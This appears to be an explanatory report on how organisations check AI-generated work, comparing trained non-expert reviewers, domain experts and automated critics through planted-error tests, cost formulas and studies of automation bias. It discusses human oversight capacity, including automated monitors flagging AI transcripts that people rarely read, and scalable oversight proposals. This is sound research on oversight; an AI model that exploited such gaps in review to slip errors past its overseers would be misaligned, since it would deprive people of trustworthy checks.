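# Whether to train non-expert reviewers or route AI output to experts and automated critics

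## The four ways to check AI-generated work

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to write reports, software or advice need to find the mistakes before anyone acts on the work. They have broadly four options: train ordinary staff to check the work, send it to specialists, run a second AI system over it, or narrow the task until a non-specialist can check the result.

Suppose a company that manages office buildings wants to know whether to replace its gas boilers with heat pumps. A manager asks an AI agent (a system that searches, reads and writes over many steps without a person directing each one) for a research report. The agent returns sixty pages containing about 300 factual claims, and one sentence is false: "In a field trial, the pumps kept their rated efficiency down to −20 °C." The engineers who ran the trial reported that the pumps kept running at −20 °C, but that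 their coefficient of performance (the units of heat they deliver for each unit of electricity) fell from 3.9 to 1.8. If the company believes the sentence, it will order an electricity supply too small for the coldest weather.

The company is invented, but the proportions are realistic. One research report can contain hundreds of claims, and a single claim can take hours to verify (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, *DeepFact*, 2026). *AgenticFinBench* (2026) tested 18 agent set-ups on 230 real financial requests and found that only 0.03% to 2.38% of claims were hallucinations, defined as claims unsupported by the agent's own record and refuted by outside evidence. Yet between 0.9% and 47% of responses, depending on the set-up, contained at least one. Small rates add up over a long document. If each of 300 claims had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being false, about 26% of reports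 would contain at least one false claim. A false sentence can also look ordinary. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) lists as a hallucination a sentence about a Japanese study of what consumers will pay for safer food, and that sentence would not look out of place in any market report.

### Who or what could find the sentence

The manager could give the report to an office worker, who would then be a non-expert reviewer, a person who checks AI output without specialist knowledge of its subject. The office worker could check the report against the trial report, but only if they think to do so and can understand the trial report's table.

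A heating engineer is a domain expert, someone with professional or research-level knowledge of the subject. The engineer may not need the source, because they know that heat pumps lose efficiency in the cold and the sentence looks wrong to them. But the same report will also cover electricity tariffs, tax relief and planning law, where the engineer is a non-expert too. Huang and colleagues warn that verification can become much harder even slightly outside one's own field.

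An automated critic is an AI system that looks for errors in another system's output and reports them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells one for software. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that searches each pull request (a proposed change to a body of code) for bugs, tests the suspected bugs to remove false ones, and ranks the rest by severity. A person still decides whether to approve the change. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25. A critic like this could open every source behind the heat-pump report, which no office worker is likely to do.

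The remaining option is to change the reviewer's task. The company can make the agent print the relevant source passage beside each claim, and give the office worker a checklist for confirming that the passage has the same number, with the same unit, about the same thing. The worker then has to judge whether the claim and the passage agree, which takes much less knowledge of heat pumps. The weakness is that a claim can match a mistaken source, and a claim with no source can be correct. *AgenticFinBench* measured the second problem and found that if every unsupported claim were counted as a hallucination, 43% to 91% of the flagged claims would be false alarms, meaning sound work that a reviewer or critic marks as wrong.

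An organisation can also combine these methods. An office worker who can't judge the sentence can pass it to the engineer. Passing an item to a more expert or more expensive reviewer is called escalation. A routing rule decides who or what checks each item first, such as the checklist for every figure and the engineer for any figure that determines the size of equipment. Pairing a person with a critic is most useful when it produces complementarity, meaning that the two together are more accurate than either alone. This isn't guaranteed, because a person who overrules a good critic when it is right can make the pair less accurate than the critic alone.

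### Measuring a check

The catch rate is the share of real errors that a reviewer or critic finds. If a hundred reports each contain one false sentence and the office worker has a catch rate of 30%, the seventy false sentences that get through are the residual error. A catch rate means little without a count of false alarms, since a reviewer who marks every sentence as wrong has a catch rate of 100%.

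Nobody knows how many errors a real report contains, so researchers usually measure catch rates by planting known errors in the review queue. Huang and colleagues did this to PhD-level specialists who were checking reports in their own fields. A quarter of the claims in each batch had known answers, with four false claims for every true one, and the specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. The method also works on AI reviewers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in research papers. Seven got past every AI reviewer, and all the systems struggled with errors of omission. That test didn't measure false alarms, and it's unknown how closely planted errors resemble natural ones.

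False alarms take time, because somebody has to refute each one. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. One expert complained that an AI reviewer had misquoted a paper's author and then called the author's claims incorrect.

### Missing knowledge and missing attention

The office worker may let the false sentence pass because they lack the knowledge to recognise it. They open the trial report and see the coefficient fall from 3.9 to 1.8, but don't realise that this number is the efficiency. Or they may know enough but never open the report, because the sentence sounds right and there are 299 others.

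A reviewer can miss an error through inattention or lack of knowledge. To tell which, someone can show the reviewer the sentence beside the table from the trial and ask whether the two agree. A reviewer who now sees the error wasn't paying enough attention, and one who still doesn't see it lacks knowledge. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a similar test on an AI reviewer that could check drafts against company statements one line at a time. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and 100% with nine, which was enough to cover every line. In a further experiment, the reviewer fixed the wrong figure all 20 times that it looked up a line exposing it, so the misses came from not looking. This is only one AI model, though, and the result isn't direct evidence about people.

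Some of the evidence about people points the same way. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Most of those misses seem unlikely to come from ignorance of medicine, though the figure alone can't rule it out. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and underweight evidence against it, may be part of the explanation. Shaw and Nave tested something similar, which they call "cognitive surrender", in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. According to the summary in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they let 1,372 people consult an AI assistant while solving short reasoning puzzles, and secretly varied whether its advice was right. People with faulty advice did worse than people with no assistant.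 Such puzzles need only simple arithmetic, so lack of knowledge was hardly the obstacle.

Reviewers may not notice that they lack the knowledge to check something. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about obscure visual details in films and always let them decline to answer. In the first experiment, participants without AI declined 36% of the questions, while those who could ask an AI model, whose answers were almost always wrong, declined 6%. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 when AI advice was available and no money was at stake. Paying people for correct answers and fining them for wrong ones helped somewhat. In a later experiment, these stakes raised the share of questions that people with AI declined from 2% to 8%, compared with 41% for people who faced the same stakes without AI. These were quiz questions,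 not document reviews, but if the effect carries over, it would weaken escalation, which depends on an office worker noticing that a sentence is beyond them.

The two causes need different training. If the reviewer lacks knowledge, the organisation has to teach the subject. An afternoon would be enough to explain the coefficient of performance, and the office worker would probably catch this sentence next time. That lesson wouldn't help them check the claims about tariffs or planning law. Learning enough to recognise an unexpected false sentence anywhere in heating engineering plausibly takes years, with a degree and then some practice. A few weeks of training on the most frequent errors might be worthwhile for a company that repeatedly orders the same kind of report.

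Training for missing attention has to build the habit of opening the source before judging the sentence and spending the most time where an error would do the most harm. Reviewers also have to practise on reports with planted errors and learn afterwards which ones they missed. A trainer could plausibly teach this in hours or days, but the habit is harder to keep up. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, paying people for each correct answer and giving them feedback shifted their overall performance, but faulty advice still lowered their accuracy. Accountability may help more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Making reviewers accountable means changing the job as well as training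 them. All these durations are rough guesses from what each skill involves, and training doesn't give reviewers more time. At five minutes a claim, checking all 300 takes 25 hours.

### Why the choice has become pressing

AI output is growing faster than the time people have to check it, and reviewers increasingly know less than the systems whose work they check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received substantive human review fell from 39% to 21%, and approvals without comment doubled. The share of changes that engineers later had to reverse stayed flat, so any loss of quality had not yet shown up in that measure. Anthropic reports that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second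 quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, a figure that Kwa (2026) analyses. Its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, of which people read about 50, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). In February, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but still failed at some simpler things, such as recovering from basic errors in long pieces of work. Models have improved a great deal since then, and on many tasks they now beat lay people and often experts.

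*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) contains a formula for the squeeze on time. It rests on human checking capacity, the amount of work that the available people can check at a stated catch rate. Call that capacity V, measured in reviewer hours. Let G be the number of items, κ the hours of human checking that each item needs, and m the share of the checking that machines can do. Then

share of work checked = m + (1 − m) × V / (κG),

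where the fraction V / (κG) stops at 1. If machines can do a fifth of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, the share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The software company fits the human part of this quite well. Reviewers per pull request fell to about 48% of the earlier level (1.5 divided by 3.1), and substantive review fell to about 54% of its earlier level. The words "at a stated catch rate" matter a lot here. Reviewers can always halve κ by reading half as carefully, and the share of work that they have nominally checked then goes up while the residual error grows.

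Scalable oversight is the study of how people can judge AI systems that know or can do more than they do. Typical proposals have two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge, or give a weaker overseer more computing power. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cautions that such methods might not scale to superhuman systems. Bodkin and colleagues know of no leading AI company that has documented using these protocols in production, and they expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to judge.

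### How people check AI output now

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest picture of ordinary checking, based on a survey of 1,503 people in the United States. The survey ran in May 2025, so it describes people's habits with older models. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. An open question then asked whether, why and how people check the results. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said "always", and 24% said they rarely or never do.

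Those figures are self-reported, and it is easy to write "always" in a free-text answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least monthly, also in May 2025, and asked how often they took specific steps such as looking up more information or reviewing the AI's sources. Fourteen said they always checked, 39 said they never did, and the rest said they checked some of the time. Nearly all (95%) were at least somewhat confident that they could judge the accuracy of what they read.

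For the heat-pump report, what prompts people to check matters more than how many check. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious, absurd or at odds with what they already know, and others check when the topic is important or the work is for a client. Kelley and colleagues warn that if people rely on suspicion, they won't check an output whose only errors are hard to spot. Only a heating engineer would easily spot the false sentence about the pumps. People who skipped checking said that the task was unimportant, that they trusted the AI, or that checking defeated the purpose of using it to save time. Some had checked at first but stopped after the results kept turning out right.

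The most common method was to compare the answer with other sources, usually through a search engine, which 25% mentioned. Some people opened the AI's links, and a few compared several AI tools or asked a human expert. Kelley and colleagues also showed respondents sample notices. Respondents disliked reminders that AI makes mistakes and preferred being told to verify the results. Several wanted more guidance, including one who wrote, "I would like to know how they want us to double check."

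## Comparing the cost and missed errors of each option

To choose among office workers, engineers and an automated critic, a company needs to know what each costs per item and what share of the errors each finds. The costs are easy to look up, but the company has to run its own test with planted errors to measure how many each option finds.

### Planting errors and counting the catches

The company takes verified items, puts one mistake into each, and mixes them into the ordinary queue without telling the reviewers which ones they are. In the heat-pump report, it might change kilowatts to kilowatt-hours, or delete the words "down to −7 °C" from a sentence about efficiency. It keeps a private record of the changes, counts how many the reviewers report, and removes every mistake before anyone uses the work.

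Planted errors can easily be too obvious. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* describes a first set so basic that it no longer separated good AI reviewers from bad ones. The replacement set included deletions, such as removing the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure. The 100 errors were sampled evenly from a list of 62 types, although nobody knows how common each type is in real papers. A company with a log of past mistakes can do better by planting each type about as often as it has occurred.

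*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) describes two ways to make test items. A company can alter the AI's output, which is quick but may produce mistakes unlike the AI's own. Or it can reuse old outputs containing AI mistakes that a person later corrected. These mistakes look natural, but because somebody has already noticed them, they are probably easier to catch than the errors nobody noticed. The measured catch rate may therefore be too high.

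A catch should count only when the reviewer names the actual fault. A very suspicious reviewer will reject plenty of bad items for the wrong reason, so *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI overseers, records "right-reason hits" separately. The company then needs two divisions:

catch rate h = planted errors reported ÷ planted errors in the queue

false-alarm rate f = sound items marked wrong ÷ sound items checked

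Measuring the false-alarm rate requires items that someone has confirmed to be sound, and confirming them takes work. Checking only the flags takes less work, but it measures the share of flags that are right, which depends on how many errors there are to find. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker of research papers found 60.0% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had inserted. People also examined all 316 flags that the checker raised on 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. That share would be much lower for the same checker on papers with few mistakes.

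Planted errors also give an estimate of how many real ones there are. If reviewers catch half of the planted errors and report 250 real ones, the queue probably held about 500. This only works if real errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

### How many planted errors are enough

If reviewers catch a share h of m planted errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(h(1−h)/m). At a catch rate of 50%, the margin is about 20 percentage points with 25 planted errors, 10 points with 100, and 5 points with 400.

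A hundred planted errors are therefore enough to learn that reviewers catch around half of the errors, but not whether a training course has raised their catch rate from 40% to 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, a company needs nearly 400 planted errors before the course and nearly 400 after it. If it handles 10,000 items a month and plants an error in one item out of a hundred, each measurement takes about four months. Reviewing the extra 100 items a month costs only $300 at $3 each, and most of the expense is in writing believable errors.

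Having many people check the same few errors gives a good estimate of how often people catch those errors, but little evidence of how well they would catch others.

### What experts caught in the EduPanel study

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each one, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had changed 34 of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the raters that the AI could be wrong but didn't tell them about the changes. They dropped eight of the altered scores because the right answer was unclear or depended on knowledge from outside the video, which left 26.

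The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, meaning they rated their agreement with the wrong score at 1 or 2 out of 5. They marked 10% of the correct scores as wrong. The catch rate rose with the size of the error, from 29% when the planted score was two points off to 41% at three points and 55% at four. Experts caught undeserved praise (51%) more often than undeserved criticism (40%).

Many of the raters who noticed an error did not change their own rating. Experts revised 21% of their ratings beside a planted error and 17% beside a correct score. A rater whose own score was right has no reason to change it, but a company that looked only at the final ratings would see almost no trace of the errors its experts had noticed. The review form has to include a direct question about objections, and someone has to act on the answers, or the errors that reviewers notice will still be residual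 errors.

The 44% is a rough figure. Twelve experts made 312 judgments, but on only 26 planted errors, so the margin of error is somewhere between 5 and 19 points. One researcher decided the correct scores after seeing the AI's comments, although the experts told planted errors from correct scores about equally well when Dong and colleagues derived the correct scores in four other ways. The experts specialized in teaching, and not always in the subject. All 12 accepted a video on meiosis that placed DNA replication in the wrong phase, a mistake the AI system flagged.

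A catch rate of 44% mixes two things: how well the experts could tell wrong scores from right ones, and how willing they were to object. Signal detection theory separates them. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, use it for people who check face-recognition systems. Adapted to catching errors, the formulas are:

sensitivity d′ = Φ⁻¹(h) − Φ⁻¹(f)

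criterion = −½ × [Φ⁻¹(h) + Φ⁻¹(f)]

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. With h = 44% and f = 10%, sensitivity is about 1.13 and the criterion about 0.72. A criterion above zero means the experts were reluctant to object. With the same sensitivity but no such reluctance, they would have caught about 71% of the errors and raised false alarms on about 29% of the sound scores, assuming the bell-curve model fits. Which criterion is better depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a false alarm.

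### The cost formula and a monthly example

With a catch rate in hand, a company can put each option on the same scale:

total cost = N×c + F + N×e×(1−h)×L

N is the number of items, c the cost of reviewing one item, F any fixed cost such as training, e the share of items that contain an error, h the share of those errors that review catches, and L the average loss from an error that gets through.

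**All the inputs in this example are invented.** A company produces 10,000 AI-written items a month, and 5% of them contain an error. Each missed error costs $400. Untrained non-expert reviewers cost $3 an item and catch 40% of errors. Training them costs $1,000 a month and raises their catch rate to 50%. Domain experts cost $20 an item and catch 65%.

The remaining option is an automated critic at $0.50 an item, with experts checking whatever it flags. The critic flags 60% of the 500 errors and 10% of the 9,500 sound items, which makes 300 real errors and 950 false alarms. Experts check these 1,250 flags at $20 each, which costs $25,000, and the critic costs another $5,000. The experts confirm 90% of the 300 real errors, so the company catches 270 errors and misses 230. In the formula, c is $3 and h is 54%.

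| Option | Cost of checking | Errors missed | Total if L = $400 | Total if L = $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | $0 | 500 | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Untrained non-experts | $30,000 | 300 | $150,000 | $1,230,000 |
| Trained non-experts | $31,000 | 250 | $131,000 | $1,031,000 |
| Experts on everything | $200,000 | 175 | $270,000 | $900,000 |
| Critic, then experts on the flags | $30,000 | 230 | $122,000 | $950,000 |

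Narrowing the task has no row of its own because it changes c and h for whoever does the checking.

If each missed error costs $400, an automated critic backed by experts is the cheapest option. Sending everything to experts costs more than not checking at all, because the company would spend $200,000 to prevent $130,000 in losses. Training looks worthwhile because it pays for itself if reviewers catch 2.5 more errors a month, and here they catch 50 more. But 250 errors a month still get through, so a company can be right to buy the training and still have a serious problem.

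### How the ranking changes

The ranking can change with inputs that a company will know only roughly, such as the cost of a missed error. If each missed error costs $4,000, having experts review everything becomes the cheapest option, at $900,000 compared with $950,000 for the critic with experts. The two options cost the same when a missed error costs about $3,090.

The experts' small lead at $4,000 disappears if they catch less than 62.5% of the errors instead of 65%, and a company would need about 1,400 planted errors to measure a catch rate that precisely. If its experts caught only 44%, like those in the EduPanel study, having them check everything would cost $1.32 million, more than using untrained non-experts.

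The critic's advantage at $400 is also sensitive to its catch rate. If it finds only 45% of the errors, its total rises to $147,500, compared with $131,000 for trained non-experts. The two options break even at a catch rate of about 55%. The 60% in the example matches the catch rate in *To Err Is Human*, but AI reviewers vary a great deal. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* the catch rate ranged from 30% to 71%, and the cost from less than a cent to about $50 a paper.

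The share of items with errors matters as much as the loss per error. If the AI improves until 0.5% of items contain an error, not checking costs $20,000 a month at $400 an error, which is less than any form of checking in the table. The same arithmetic gives a threshold for a single item. *Counting the Bandages* gives an example in which checking every line is worth the cost when the chance of error is above 4.5%.

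### What the example leaves out

The largest omission is probably the cost of false alarms in human review. The critic's total already includes the $19,000 that experts spend refuting 950 false alarms, but the human reviewers' totals include no such cost. If trained non-experts also marked 10% of sound items as wrong, and an expert had to look at each one, their total would rise from $131,000 to $150,000. Training would then be a worse option than even the critic that finds only 45% of the errors.

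The example also assumes every error costs the same, but a few errors may account for most of the loss. It leaves out the cost of setting up the critic, the cost of correcting the errors that reviewers find, and any limit on how many experts the company can hire. If $20 buys ten minutes of an expert's time, checking 10,000 items a month takes about 1,670 hours, or roughly ten full-time experts.

Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, worked through a similar choice using real records of errors. SNAP is the US programme that helps low-income households buy food, and from October 2027 states that get 6% or more of their payments wrong (measured in dollars) will have to pay part of the benefits. Chohlas-Wood simulated three ways to check cases before payment:

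- Experienced staff check the cases that a statistical model ranks as most likely to contain errors. Each part of a case takes ten minutes, and staff have a 50% chance of correcting what is wrong with it.
- An AI system flags specific discrepancies and staff check each flag. A flag takes five minutes, and staff correct 80% of the real errors.
- Staff check the flags first, and then search the riskiest cases among those without flags.

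Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the 6% threshold, AI flags alone brought 19 below it, the risk model alone 25, and the combination 26. At the median, the risk model alone cost about seven times as much as the combination. The ranking changed from state to state. In California, AI flags worked quickly, and the risk model needed about ten times as much staff time to reach the threshold. In Massachusetts, the AI ran out of detectable errors while the state was still above 6%. It could not detect wages from a job that the applicant never mentioned, for example, because no document in the case file shows them.

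The payment errors in this study are real, but the catch rates are assumptions. Chohlas-Wood says the AI's ability to find such errors is still an open question. The simulation also leaves out development costs. However, the combination kept its advantage under a wide range of other assumptions.

The invented company could combine methods in the same way, by having trained non-experts read the 8,750 items that the critic didn't flag. This would cost $27,250, including training. If they caught half of the 200 errors among those items, the monthly total would fall to $109,250, lower than any option in the table. But the critic missed those 200 errors, and people may find them harder to catch as well. The second reading would cost more than it saves if reviewers caught fewer than 34% of them.

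### Why the catch rate doesn't stay fixed

The formula uses a fixed catch rate, but the real rate changes as the AI improves, and there are at least three reasons to expect it to fall.

The errors that better systems still make are harder for people to catch. Edakoth and colleagues showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces, including pairs of different people that a commercial face-recognition algorithm had wrongly matched. An algorithm makes fewer wrong matches at a stricter security setting, but the volunteers were less likely to catch the ones that remained. They also did better with some algorithms than with others, although all four had comparable accuracy. A company that switches to a new AI model should therefore measure again how well its reviewers catch errors, even if the new model makes errors at the same rate as the old one.

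People also miss more when there is less to find. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied people looking for cancerous cells in microscope images. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, students missed 51.1% of those cells on average. Taking a majority vote of seven people raised the miss rate slightly, because a vote amplifies whatever mistake most people are making.

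Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling platform. They mixed test images, on which users got feedback, with ordinary images, 20% of which showed a cancerous cell. When they raised the share of cancerous cells among the test images from 20% to 50%, users missed fewer cancerous cells on the ordinary images but raised more false alarms. So planting errors and giving reviewers feedback on them can change how they judge other items. A test queue like the one Huang and colleagues gave to PhD-level specialists, in which one claim in five was a known falsehood, may make reviewers look more alert than they would be on ordinary work. However, Epping's users judged images, not AI output, and the experiment doesn't show whether planted errors have the same effect without feedback.

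Reviewers may also put in less effort when the AI is confident. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found this in a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Seeing the AI fail can make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervising an AI agent fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are too small to show how fast the effect fades.

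### What it costs to keep reviewers looking

Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon make an economic argument about the problem of effort in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

For example, suppose that carefully inspecting one item takes effort that a reviewer values at $1, and catches half of the errors. The company can't observe this effort, so it pays the reviewer a reward R for each item that ends up correct. When 5% of items contain an error, careful inspection raises the chance of a correct result by only 2.5 percentage points (5% × 50%). The reviewer gains from inspecting only if 2.5% of R is at least $1, so R has to be $40 an item. Most of that money pays for items the AI got right on its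 own. For 10,000 items a month, the company pays about $390,000, far more than the $200,000 that the errors would cost if nobody checked. If the AI's error rate falls to 1%, R has to be $200 and the monthly bill rises to nearly $2 million.

Yin and colleagues prove that when pay is proportional to accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/e, where e is the AI's error rate. They also prove that under any other scheme that bases pay only on the accuracy of the finished work, such as a bonus for a high overall score, the required pay still grows without limit as e approaches zero, though possibly more slowly.

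According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational company may respond by limiting its use of AI, accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Wharton also suggests using AI that is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others, so that people know where to look for errors. Cachon also advises making inspection faster or easier. In the calculation above, halving the reviewer's effort halves the pay required.

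Alternatively, Yin and colleagues propose that the company plant errors in a small share of items and pay a bonus only when a reviewer corrects one. If it planted errors in 1% of items, a careful reviewer would have a 0.5% chance per item of earning the bonus, so a $200 bonus would justify a dollar's worth of effort on each item. Reviewers would catch about 50 of the 100 planted errors in a month, and the bonuses would cost $10,000 no matter how rare the AI's own errors became.

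This depends on reviewers being unable to recognise a planted error without doing the inspection, so realistic errors matter for pay as well as for measurement. It also assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort. Many people check carefully because they take pride in the work or have to answer for the result, so motivating them may cost much less than the model implies. In Wharton's view, professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. Yin and colleagues didn't test their method, which also chooses which items people should label, on working reviewers. In experiments that assumed a particular relation between effort and accuracy, it needed 70–80% less money than the alternatives for equally precise results.

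## How much training improves non-expert reviewers

A bonus for correcting planted errors gives reviewers a reason to look for errors, but it doesn't help them recognise one. Most companies would try to teach that skill with a training course. There is less evidence that such courses work than one might expect, and some of the best-known results measure something else.

A manager could learn most of what they need to know from an experiment that trained a random half of a group of office workers, planted errors in everyone's queue, and compared the two halves' catch rates and false alarms right after the course and again some months later. None of the studies discussed here ran such an experiment. They tested physicians, medical students, schoolchildren and online volunteers, and most measured something other than errors found in AI-written documents.

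### Three kinds of training

Training can teach AI literacy, meaning how large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) produce text, how they go wrong and how to question their answers. It can teach the subject of the reports, such as how heat pumps work. Or it can have reviewers practice on items with planted errors and tell them after each one whether they were right.

| Training | Time it takes | Cause of missed errors it addresses |
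|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 4 minutes to 20 hours in the studies below | Missing attention |
| Subject instruction | About 1.5 hours for one narrow task, years for a whole field | Missing knowledge |
| Practice on errors with feedback | Under half an hour for a short exercise, perhaps 6 hours for ten types of error | Missing attention, and missing knowledge of errors that recur |

Practice addresses both causes, because a reviewer who has missed three wrong units in a row will start checking units and know what a wrong one looks like.

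The six hours are a rough estimate. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that people need about seven practice opportunities to master one piece of knowledge. If each type of error counts as one piece, ten types take 70 items, or just under six hours at five minutes each. At the same rate, the 62 types of error in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* would take about 36 hours.

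### What errors remain after 20 hours of AI literacy

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial for which Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, saw the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

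Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given altered advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

Both groups had taken the course and only the advice differed, so the 14-point loss measures how much harm wrong advice still does after training, not the effect of the course. Untrained physicians might have lost 30 points or the same 14, but the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell which. Another trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation, since all 60 of its participants had been trained.

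Physicians also did worse on the altered cases than the average shows. Those given unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, against 76.1% for those whose advice was altered in three cases. If the whole difference came from those three cases, the second group was right on only about 62% of them. That figure doesn't measure how often physicians caught bad advice, because some never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

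Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the effect resembles that of any wrong information. A textbook with the same three errors might have done just as much damage, and the trial had no group that received the errors from a textbook or a colleague. If they are right, reviewers would gain more from learning to verify claims from any source than from a course on how language models work. There is some evidence that the source matters. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people followed advice from a language model 83% of the time and advice from another person 65% of the time. But the human advisers were other participants in the experiment, and a physician would presumably give more weight to a textbook than to a fellow participant.

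Physicians, unlike lay people, can also form their own diagnosis and compare the AI's with it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which physicians used an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while lay people were more likely to adopt the explanation as their own. Even the physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first. An office worker reading about heat pumps has no opinion of their own to start from, so the same 20 hours of training would probably leave more errors undetected.

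The same group has since tested an addition to the course. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from a newer ChatGPT, again with errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the AI's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, computed from the ratings of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light is in effect a simple automated critic that pointed to the cases needing a second look, which a general course can't do.

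### Lessons in questioning the answers

Two studies compared people who had an AI-literacy lesson with people who didn't, and they point in different directions.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 in a French middle school. Seventy-six of them attended a two-hour workshop on how language models fail, how to judge an answer and when to ask again. Two days later, all 116 solved six science problems with an AI model's help. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of these prompts left out information the AI needed.

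Pupils who took the workshop accepted 51.5% of the inadequate prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. The two groups accepted good prompts about equally often. After accepting an inadequate prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other group. They were also better at telling whether the AI's answer was correct, but their final answers improved only slightly, from 10.3 to 11.4 out of 20.

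The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random, so the workshop classes may have been better at science to begin with. The analysis leaves out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. A suggested prompt with missing information is also very different from a false sentence in a sixty-page report. Still, this is the best sign so far that a couple of hours of training can make people push back on an AI, at least for two days.

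The other study was randomised but very small. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 19 Estonian high-school students a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it, which took about four minutes to read. Another 17 got only a short introduction. All the students then solved eight mathematics puzzles alongside ChatGPT's suggested answers, four of which were wrong. Students who had read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 37% of the correct answers, compared with 19%, a statistically significant difference.

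If a rejected wrong answer counts as a catch and a rejected correct answer as a false alarm, sensitivity was about 0.73 for the students without the lesson and 0.37 for those with it. If anything, the lesson made students worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With only 36 students, the exact values don't deserve much weight. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake, so short texts don't always backfire.

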